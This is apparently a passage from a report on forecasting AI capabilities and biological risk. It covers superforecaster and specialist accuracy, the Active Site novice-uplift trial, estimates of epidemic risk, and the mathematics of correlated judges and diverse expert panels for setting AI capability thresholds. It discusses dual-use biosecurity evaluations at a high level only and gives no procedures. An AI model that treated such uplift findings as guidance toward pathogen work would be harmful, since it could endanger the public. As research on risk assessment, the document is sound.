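| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups thought the actual results were unlikely, but the specialists considered them about two and a half times as probable as the other group did. Four questions are a small sample, and these four results came from the same wave of progress, so they are closer to one observation than to four.

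Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The superforecasters came closer on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. The superforecasters expected less change than the specialists did in both AI and climate technology. This made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology, so a group's score depends a good deal on which questions the organisers ask.

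Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Even the median of all participants' forecasts, though much more accurate than a typical individual, did not beat the trend rule. An institute that wants to know when models will reach a given test score should plot the trend first, then ask its judges why progress might depart from it. Educated members of the public did far worse than either group, at about the third percentile of participants.

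Biologists underestimated AI in their own field too. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported the views of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. More than half of the specialists had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. Most participants expected that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments, until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already reached that level by April 2025. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI abilities, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their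 own specialties.

Forecasters have since raised their expectations, though perhaps not by enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question asked for forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among specialists, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was most of the increase that specialists expected by the end of the year.

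Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than specialists. Their median date for an 8-hour time horizon was 2028, against 2030 for specialists and 2037 for the public. The same survey asked about AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median specialist and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, specialists expected it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047. Those dates are too distant to score, and the specialists were very unsure of theirs, giving a 25% chance to 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance to dates after 2065.

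Consulting only one eminent specialist when setting a threshold is very risky. In an earlier paper on the same panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

### Forecasts of how much models help people

Capability thresholds usually concern what a person can do with a model, but test scores describe only the model. The best evidence on this comes from a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally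 block dangerous biology questions. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus.

Five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, compared with four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

Before anyone knew the results, the institute had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict both figures. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these medians:

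| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. With so few successes in the trial, the true rates could plausibly be as high as about 15% without AI and 13% with it. The superforecasters' first figure fits that range and their second is just above it, while both of the virologists' figures are far outside. The virologists were the least accurate group even though they knew the work best. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner with no teacher, or pictured the students they usually see, who chose the subject and have a supervisor.

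The evidence for a gap between the groups is weak, even though the gap looks large. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and got a p-value of 0.065 for the forecasts with AI and 0.179 for those without. A p-value of 0.065 means that if virologists really forecast like the others, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about 6.5% of the time. For superforecasters against all the specialists, the p-values were 0.239 with AI and 0.727 without. None of the four meets the usual 0.05 standard for statistical significance.

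Parry and colleagues resampled their respondents at random many times. In more than 75% of these samples, superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. They call this ordering robust, which seems too strong if it can fail in nearly a quarter of samples. They also warn that a "single, somewhat noisy result" cannot settle whether forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the field.

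Both success rates were low, so anyone who guessed low did well. The superforecasters may have reasoned better about beginners in laboratories, or they may have just been expecting little, a habit that helped them on hydrogen but hurt them on the Mathematical Olympiad. A trial in which AI helped a great deal would have distinguished between these explanations.

The superforecasters' advantage also shrinks on uplift itself. Their medians imply that AI would add 8 percentage points to the success rate, doubling it, while the virologists' imply a rise of 10 points, or about a third. Comparing medians gives only a rough idea of what individuals expected. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups' ratios fall within that interval, and the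 virologists' is closer to the estimate of 1.4. The superforecasters were clearly better at predicting how few novices would succeed without AI. An institute needs that figure too, because the same ratio means far more extra successes when the starting rate is high.

### Between the test and the laboratory

Judges expected AI to reach expert scores years later than it did, and to help novices in the laboratory more than it did. The two errors are compatible because a novice can fail to get good advice from a model or fail to carry it out.

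AI helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. But the models alone often did better still, so the novices were not making full use of them. In the Active Site trial, participants with AI found it less helpful by the eighth week than in the second, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

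The trial doesn't show that AI was useless in the laboratory either. Hong and colleagues followed progress through 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. AI users also did better at cell culture, one of the core tasks, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, though this difference wasn't statistically significant either. Nine full successes among 153 people are too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

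Some of the failures came from bad advice, which newer models may not give. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examined one planning stage that participants could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who reached that stage, only 29 took a workable plan into the laboratory, and 12 of those succeeded. The mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice at this stage, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Specialists still disagree about how much protection attackers' lack of laboratory experience now provides. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely on it too much.

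Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models. Leading models already match or exceed experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks that AI agents carry out with software tools, but this too tests the models rather than people using them. The developer Reflection ran a small trial comparing how well its new model and a rival model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The participants did no laboratory work, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the result as not statistically significant. The company says its laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage.

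The choice of participants also matters. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise a bad answer. Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons covers people with this level of training. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but they could test this on only one task and their participants had little experience to compare.

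Parry and colleagues' respondents originally expected 27% of an AI group to succeed with mid-2025 models. After learning the 2025 result, they predicted that only 7% would succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% by 2030. They may have overcorrected, since they made the new forecasts before the reanalysis traced part of the failure to errors that newer models avoid, and repeating the trial would help show whether they did.

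### Forecasts of harm

The estimates that matter most for a threshold are the hardest to score. In the July 2025 study, the median specialist estimated a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. Superforecasters gave similar answers. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the specialists' median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

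Oddly, a high test score raised the median more than a practical ability that half of all non-experts would share. The difference is small and may be noise, but it is a reason not to read much into the exact figures. The later forecast is more puzzling. AI had already matched the virologists, so the specialists' own answers pointed to a risk of about 1.5%, yet when the institute later surveyed the 77 respondents about the Active Site trial, their median for a very similar disaster in 2028 was still 0.3%.

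The two surveys had different samples and slightly different definitions, and some respondents may not have known about o3's result. Conditional questions may also distort the estimates. Someone who expects AI to match virologists in 2035 will, when asked to suppose it has happened, tend to imagine the AI of 2035, with many other abilities. But o3 passed the test without those abilities. An institute that attaches a conditional estimate from such a survey to a test score may therefore set its threshold too low. It should ask again once a model reaches the score.

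The trial's result changed opinions about harm only a little. Of the 65 people who answered the follow-up survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a later laboratory trial in which the success rate was five times as high with AI as without (25% against 5%), the median roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. Respondents differed from one another far more than the median moved. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

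Specialists and superforecasters agree more closely when they work through the same risk model. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) breaks the risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker into six quantities, such as the number of people with the necessary skills and the share who would try. Righetti estimated that the yearly risk would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI gave another 10% of science graduates the skill to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the work, including his estimates, before giving their own, which may have drawn their answers towards his. Their median estimates were 0.1% without this AI help and 0.6% with it, but the range around the second figure ran from 0.1% to 3.3%.

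Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't seem to show whom to trust on large risks. In the 2022 tournament, it was almost uncorrelated with participants' views on long-term dangers. The respondents who best predicted the Active Site results gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, not far from the whole sample's 0.3%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reviewed older comparisons, including forecasts of biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. It preferred superforecasters' estimates to specialists', but called the evidence scant.

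### What developers have predicted

None of these studies separately scores people who work at frontier AI companies. Developers make public predictions, but these are seldom specific enough to score. In 2025 OpenAI warned, in a passage that Righetti quotes, that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. In the Active Site trial, models from that summer gave novices no significant advantage. That doesn't prove OpenAI wrong, because it didn't say when its models would reach that point or how much help would count as meaningful.

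In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but he didn't say whose code he meant. That October he said it was true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Critics replied that it was nowhere near true of the software industry as a whole.

OpenAI's later tests supported its early suspicion that its Astra model had crossed the top cybersecurity threshold. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and announced the outcome. It had first said it "could not rule out" a crossing, which might mean a probability of 5% or 60%. Outsiders can't yet check the forecast behind Anthropic's November declaration on AI research.

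Staff at Anthropic, an AI developer, expect more of AI by 2030 than the US public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of them expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, against 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, against 5% of US workers. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff were surveyed in August 2026. It adds that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, so they disagreed mainly about the future.

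The 91% is the share of staff who said yes, and some of them may have been only just confident enough to do so. Nobody can score their answers before 2030. Outside forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise, which is some reason to take the staff seriously. But making a Nobel-level discovery or doing a whole job is closer to practical work than to a test, and outsiders overestimated how much AI would help with practical work. No published evidence shows whether developers make that mistake more or less often than outsiders. The staff's employer also gains if people believe in its products.

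Company leaders predict faster AI progress than outside specialists do. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. An institute could start a track record for developers by asking each company to give a dated probability to someone outside the company before an important test.

### Whom to ask about which facts

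| Question | Whom to ask first | Support for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| What can an unreleased model do, and how do customers use the released ones? | Developers, with outside testers checking | Only they have full access, but nobody has scored their estimates |
| When will models reach a given test score? | AI specialists and superforecasters, starting from the trend | Specialists did better on four results from the 2022 tournament, but both groups were too slow |
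| How many people will succeed at a task, with and without AI? | Superforecasters, after a briefing from laboratory specialists | One trial, with no significant difference between the groups |
| Is the test task a fair substitute for the real one, and where would a plan fail? | Laboratory specialists | Their training and experience, but no scored record |
| How much would a given uplift raise the chance of an attack? | Specialists and superforecasters, working through the same risk model | Similar medians in one small review, and no outcomes to score |

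The advice to start from the trend has the broadest support, because no group in the tournament beat trend-based forecasts over 38 questions. Those forecasts work only while a test can still measure improvement, and they can't predict what a high score will mean in a laboratory.

The case for asking superforecasters about novices' success is much weaker, and a single repeat of the Active Site trial could overturn it. Dropping the virologists because of it would be a mistake. They overestimated novices, but the institute still needs them to explain what novices would have to do. A superforecaster who has heard that explanation may forecast better than one who has not, though none of the trial forecasts tested this.

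The record doesn't justify preferring either group's estimates of the chance of an attack. The institute should ask both and publish the full range of their answers, because a median of 0.3% on its own hides how widely the estimates vary, from 0.005% to 1%.

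## When a more varied panel is more accurate

In the Active Site trial, about 7% of the novices without AI succeeded. The median forecast was 8% among superforecasters and 30% among virologists. Suppose a third judge had said 16%. An institute that didn't yet know the result could have averaged the three forecasts and got 18%, which is much more accurate than the virologists' forecast but much less accurate than the superforecasters'. Whether mixing judges improves accuracy depends on how accurate each one is and how similar their errors are.

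### What averaging does to error

The average of 18 misses the truth by 11 points, so its squared error is 121. The judges' own squared errors are 1, 81 and 529, which average 203.7. The spread of the estimates, meaning their average squared distance from 18, is 82.7. Subtracting the spread from 203.7 gives exactly 121, and the same relation holds for any set of guesses:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

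To derive the identity, let T be the truth, x one judge's guess and m the panel's average. The judge's error, x − T, is the sum of (x − m) and (m − T), so its square is (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − T) + (m − T)². When this is averaged over all the judges, the first term becomes the spread. The middle term disappears because the distances above and below the average cancel out, and the last term stays the same because it is equal for every judge. The average squared error is therefore the spread plus the squared error of the average, and subtracting the spread from both sides gives the identity. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) includes a proof for unequal weights. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls the equal-weight version the diversity prediction theorem.

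It follows that the average can't have a larger squared error than a typical member of the panel. Many people underestimate how much averaging helps. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) told 96 adults about five forecasters whose typical errors were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people, and asked how large the error would be if they averaged all five forecasts. Sixty-seven answered 30, which is right only if the forecasters always miss on the same side. When some guess too high and others too low, their errors partly cancel.

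More disagreement doesn't necessarily mean less error, because changing one guess usually changes both terms on the right of the identity. If the virologists had said 42 instead of 30, the spread would have risen from 82.7 to 210.7 and the squared error of the average from 121 to 225. If they had said 0, the spread would have fallen to 42.7 and the squared error to 1. A guess of 0 helps because it falls on the other side of the truth. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) found that in professional forecasts of the US economy, the average tended to have a larger error when the spread was wider. Forecasters probably disagree most in the periods that are hardest to predict, so an institute shouldn't take a wide range of answers as a sign that the average is right.

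Spread among the guesses also doesn't correct an error that everyone shares. If all three original guesses were 10 points higher, the spread would still be 82.7, but the average would be 21 points off, with a squared error of 441.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Judges share errors to different degrees, and the usual measure is the error correlation, r. It is 0 if one judge's errors have no relation to another's from question to question, and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly. Suppose that each judge's errors average out to zero over many questions and have a variance (average squared size) of 1. The average of n independent judges then has an error variance of 1/n. If every pair has correlation r, the variance is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n instead, because each judge's error also overlaps with those of the n − 1 others. The panel is as accurate as this many independent judges:

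n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between any two judges' errors is r = 0.6, a panel of ten is about as accurate as 1.6 independent judges, and a panel of a hundred is about as accurate as 1.7. However many judges are added, the panel can't be more accurate than 1/r independent judges.

An outsider now joins the ten judges. Her error variance is 2, which makes her a worse judge than any of them, but her errors are independent of theirs.

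| Panel | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|
| Ten similar judges | 0.64 |
| Eleven similar judges | 0.636 |
| A hundred similar judges | 0.60 |
| Ten similar judges and the outsider, equal weights | 0.55 |
| Ten similar judges and the outsider, best weights | 0.48 |

Adding the outsider improves the panel more than adding 90 colleagues would. At equal weights, she would still help if her error variance were as high as 13. The best weights are 24% for her and 7.6% for each of the others, but an institute can calculate these only if it knows the variances and correlations. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) shows that when judges fall into clusters whose errors are independent of each other, the best combination averages each cluster first and then takes a weighted average. If the institute treated the outsider as her own cluster and guessed that she should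 get half the weight, the variance would be 0.66, slightly worse than leaving her out.

Her value also depends heavily on how independent her errors are. If they had a correlation of 0.3 with everyone else's, adding her at equal weight would reduce the variance only to 0.62. The formula also leaves out constant bias. If all the judges overestimate novices by 5 points on average, the panel does too, whatever its effective size.

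### How correlated real judges are

In *Wisdom or Madness* (2025), Roger Cooke, a mathematician who has run expert panels for decades, studied 40 panels with a total of 698 experts and 586 questions whose answers were known. For each expert and question, he worked out where the true answer fell in the expert's stated probability distribution, then correlated these positions between experts. The mean correlation was 0.39. If experts' errors are correlated to about the same degree, a panel of 17, roughly the average size in his data, is equivalent to between two and three independent judges.

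Cooke's other results give little support to simple rules about panel size or agreement among experts. Larger panels tended to have better-calibrated members, but averaging their best guesses tended to give larger percentage errors, partly because a few experts were wrong by enormous factors. Experts whose ranges agreed most with the others' tended to be the better ones in panels that were well calibrated overall, but the worse ones in badly calibrated panels. Agreement is therefore useful evidence only if there is another reason to trust the panel.

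AI models can share errors even more than people do. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. Three leading models from three different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The errors of ten judges built from smaller open models had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to 3.5. Combining leading and open models raised the equivalent number of independent judges, but not enough to make up for the open models being much less accurate. A majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

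Asking one model the same question many times adds almost no information. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.5 million rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities from 15 fairly small models. Thirty answers from the same model were worth 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models would be worth 1.65.

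Correlation matters most when a panel is unanimous. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If 14 advisers are independent, they will all be wrong on about one question in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.2 in the simulation's underlying variables, they will all be wrong on about one in 2,000, and with 0.5, about one in 66. If all 14 of a developer's reviewers consider a model safe, their agreement may be far weaker evidence than it seems.

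### Hong and Page's theorem and its critics

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger claim for variety in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), arguing that a team picked at random can beat a team of the best individuals. They summed this up as "diversity trumps ability", and advocates of diversity have cited the result in university policy and in a brief to the US Supreme Court.

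The main evidence is a computer simulation in which agents look for the highest point on a ring of 2,000 points with random heights from 1 to 100. Each agent has three step sizes, such as 3, 7 and 12. It tries them in turn, moves whenever a step leads to a higher point, and stops when none does. In a team, the next agent starts where the last one stopped, until none of them can get any higher. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated this with teams of nine on 1,000 landscapes. Teams of randomly chosen agents reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for teams of the best individual agents, and the random team won 97.6% of the time. On any one landscape, the best individuals use nearly the same steps, so they all get stuck in the same places.

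Hong and Page added a theorem to explain the result. It assumes that every agent sometimes gets stuck short of the best solution, that when one does, some other agent can find an improvement, and that there is a single best agent. Under these assumptions, a random team from a large enough pool will beat a team of the pool's top performers.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both parts in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She showed that the theorem is false as stated, because it fails when two points can have the same height, and argued that the corrected version is trivial. A team of 50 agents drawn at random from six kinds almost certainly includes all six, which by assumption always reach the top together. The best 50 of 10,000 such agents are all copies of the single best agent, which by assumption sometimes gets stuck. The random team wins because it includes every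 kind of agent, and no real employer could hire 50 copies of one applicant. Thompson also reran the simulation with teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure. These teams did worse than the typical random team, so she attributed the random teams' success to randomness rather than diversity.

Her critics answered some of these objections. According to Grim and colleagues, Page showed in 2015 that the problem with equal heights is easy to fix, and Daniel Kuehn argued in 2017 that most of her other objections don't affect how political theorists use the result. Grim and colleagues also tested her explanation by building teams that covered as many different step sizes as possible. These teams beat the random teams by a significant margin. Hong and Page had measured diversity badly, but a team does seem to benefit from trying more kinds of step.

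Thompson's point that the theorem nearly restates its assumptions still stands, and Grim and colleagues found a more practical limit. On a random landscape, doing well on one problem doesn't predict doing well on the next, so the "best" agents are lucky rather than expert. When the researchers made neighbouring points more alike, skill carried over between landscapes, and teams of the best individuals won by a small margin. When the agents also had a wider choice of step sizes, random teams did better again. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) derives an "ability trumps diversity" theorem by changing the assumptions. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that models like these can't reliably show when.

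The simulation also assumes that everyone recognises a higher point once somebody has found it. This roughly fits listing the ways a model could lead to harm, which is one part of setting a threshold. If a laboratory technician notices a route that ten virologists missed, the virologists can check it and add it to the risk model. The assumption doesn't fit estimating how likely the route is, because nobody can tell just by looking at estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% which is closer to the truth. When a panel is estimating probabilities, the correlation between its members' errors is a much better guide to who belongs on it.

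### Experiments on who is in the group

Organisers often seek variety by mixing people of different sexes, ages and ethnic groups. De Oliveira and Nisbett (2018), in *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*, used simulations and surveys to test when this makes a small crowd more accurate. Group membership must predict people's answers, the groups must differ at least moderately, and their average answers must fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the truth is 7 and two groups average 12 and 16, mixing them equally gives 14, which is worse than using the first group alone. If the second group averages 4 instead, mixing gives 8, which is closer to the truth than either group's average. The surveys rarely met all three conditions, and the gain from demographic diversity was usually very small.

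Sheen Levine and colleagues found a larger benefit, but in an experiment where people interacted. They randomly assigned participants in South East Asia and North America to trade in ethnically mixed or ethnically uniform markets. The traders had seen who else was in their market but couldn't see one another while trading. *Hidden figures* reports that prices in the mixed markets fitted true values 58% better. One possible explanation is that people check a price more carefully when they don't assume that others think as they do. An institute that only collects and averages separate answers wouldn't get that benefit.

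The University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018), a summary of de Oliveira and Nisbett's study, notes that diverse boards and juries can still help represent people's interests fairly. Affected people have a claim to help set the risk tolerance whether or not they improve a forecast. If an institute justified their seats by accuracy, it would have to withdraw them whenever the evidence that they improve accuracy was weak.

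Selecting judges by skill has better support. In the draft of a study published in 2014, Mannes and colleagues analyzed 40 sets of laboratory data, with nearly 1,400 participants, and about 28,000 forecasts of US economic indicators made between 1969 and 2009. They ranked the judges by past accuracy and averaged only the top few. Groups of three to six almost always beat the single top-ranked judge, and did as well as or better than the whole panel. Relying on the top-ranked judge alone is risky because rankings change a lot. The most accurate of about 50 economists in late 2005 ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation in the next half-year.

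The formula for correlated judges helps explain why small groups do so well. With r = 0.6, three equally good judges have an error variance of 0.73 and ten have 0.64. Leaving out seven people raises the error only slightly, so the smaller group is more accurate if those seven are noticeably worse. But an institute that picks its top five by score alone may end up with five people who make the same mistakes. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found this with AI forecasters on 113 yes-or-no questions. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate of the five models tested, yet dropping it hurt the best team more than dropping any other member, because its forecasts were less like the rest. The study gives no confidence intervals, and the differences were small.

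Discussion can destroy the variety that organisers deliberately assembled. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 people answer factual questions several times. Some learned the others' answers between rounds, and they moved closer together and became more confident without the group becoming more accurate. Copies of an AI model behave similarly. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let them debate for three rounds, the spread within a team fell by 93%, but the error they shared hardly changed. Influence isn't always harmful. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on how central a few members are and on where the first estimates lie.

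The evidence on politically mixed groups also comes from group work. In *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) analysed millions of Wikipedia edits and found that teams with editors from both political sides wrote better articles than one-sided or moderate teams. The editors weren't randomly assigned to teams, so those willing to work with opponents may simply be better editors. Joshua Becker and colleagues studied one-party groups. They asked 2,240 people factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans tend to differ, then showed them the average answer of others in their own party and let them revise. These groups could also become more accurate, according to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*.

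### What to vary

The evidence supports choosing judges who differ in ways that lead them to make different errors. For an AI threshold, those differences are more likely to be in training, information, method or employer than in age or sex.

Virologists tend to have similar teachers and students, so they may overestimate beginners in the same way. A school laboratory teacher or a technician who trains newcomers would bring different experience. But including other professions doesn't guarantee that the errors will cancel out. Superforecasters and specialists both overestimated the novices in the Active Site trial, and both underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament.

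Judges who have read the same report, as Righetti's reviewers had, tend to repeat its mistakes. An institute could give every judge the basic facts but reserve some places on the panel for people with separate evidence, such as intelligence analysts, outside testers and staff at companies that sell synthetic DNA.

The easiest thing to vary is how judges reach their estimates, because an institute can do this with the judges it already has. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* reports three experiments in which some people answered intuitively and others analytically. Crowds that mixed the two did better than crowds that used only one, and the errors of intuitive and analytical judges were less correlated with each other than with those of judges of the same kind. In one experiment, mixed crowds did better even though the analytical judges were individually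 more accurate. A threshold panel could have some judges start from how often similar attacks have happened and others work through each step an attacker must complete.

People who work for the same developer see the same internal tests and depend on the same product. Ten of them together may be little more accurate than one or two independent judges, though no scored estimates from developers' staff exist to test this. Staff from a rival company would add some variety, but they work in the same industry and share many of its assumptions.

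### Estimating correlation from past answers

An institute can measure shared error if its judges have answered the same questions and it knows the results. In this invented example, three judges predicted the success rate in each of five earlier trials. The table gives their errors in percentage points, with a plus sign where the forecast was too high.

| Trial | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
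| 1 | +4 | +3 | −3 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | +6 | +5 | +2 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 | +1 |
| 5 | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| Average error | +2 | +1 | 0 |

Subtracting each judge's average error from her five errors leaves 2, −4, 4, −2 and 0 for A, and 2, −1, 4, −4 and −1 for B. Multiplying these trial by trial and adding the products gives 32. Dividing 32 by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, 40 and 38, gives a correlation of 0.82. The same calculation gives −0.16 for A and C and −0.08 for B and C. The average of the three correlations is 0.19, so by the formula these three judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones. If the institute can afford only two judges, C should be one of them. The institute should also record the average errors, since subtracting them removes any constant bias from the correlation.

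The calculation has to use the judges' errors rather than their answers. If one question is about thousands of deaths and another about a handful, everyone's answers will rise and fall together even if their mistakes are unrelated. Where the true values differ by factors of a thousand, the institute can compare the logarithms of the answers and the true values, or use Cooke's method of recording where the true value fell in each judge's distribution.

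Five questions are far too few in practice. Cooke's panels have 14 on average, and even with 14, a measured correlation of 0.39 between two people has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to 0.76. Averages over many pairs are steadier, so an institute should compare groups before individuals, for example by averaging the correlations among virologists and then those between virologists and forecasters. It should also use questions close to the real ones, because two people who make different mistakes about hydrogen prices may make the same mistake about AI. If the correlation among virologists is about 0.6, adding a fourth virologist to three reduces the error variance only from 0.73 to 0.70, and the next place on the panel should probably go to someone who isn't a virologist.

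## Questioning the judges, human and AI

Suppose an institute asks its panel how likely a model is to help a novice make a virus. The virologist pictures a new student in her laboratory, while the forecaster pictures a stranger working alone in a garage. They are answering different questions, so an average of their numbers would mean very little.

Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for questioning judges and recording their answers and how uncertain they are about them. Organisers use it to catch misunderstandings like this one, and to reduce errors that people make even when they understand the question. The details vary between fields, but the steps come in much the same order.

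### Writing the questions

A good question has an answer that someone could check, at least in principle. It states the quantity, unit, date and conditions. "Would this model significantly help novices?" has no checkable answer. A better version is "If 100 biology graduates with no training in virology try this procedure for eight weeks, using the model with its safeguards off, how many will complete it?" With this wording, every judge has the same trial in mind, even if the institute never runs it.

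People can agree on a vague phrase without noticing that they mean different things by it. In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead their office, later asked them what odds they had in mind, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

A question's conditions need the same care. A question about AI-assisted attacks should specify whether the attackers have bypassed the model's safeguards and whether the defenders also have AI. It helps to test the questions first on a few people outside the panel and have them think aloud as they answer.

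### Briefing the judges

The organisers next send every judge the same short file of evidence, such as test results and past incidents, with a note on the weaknesses of each item. Some training in probability is worth adding. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that volunteers in a US government forecasting tournament became 6% to 11% more accurate after a course of less than an hour. Organisers can also include seed questions, whose answers they know, to give the judges practice and to score them later.

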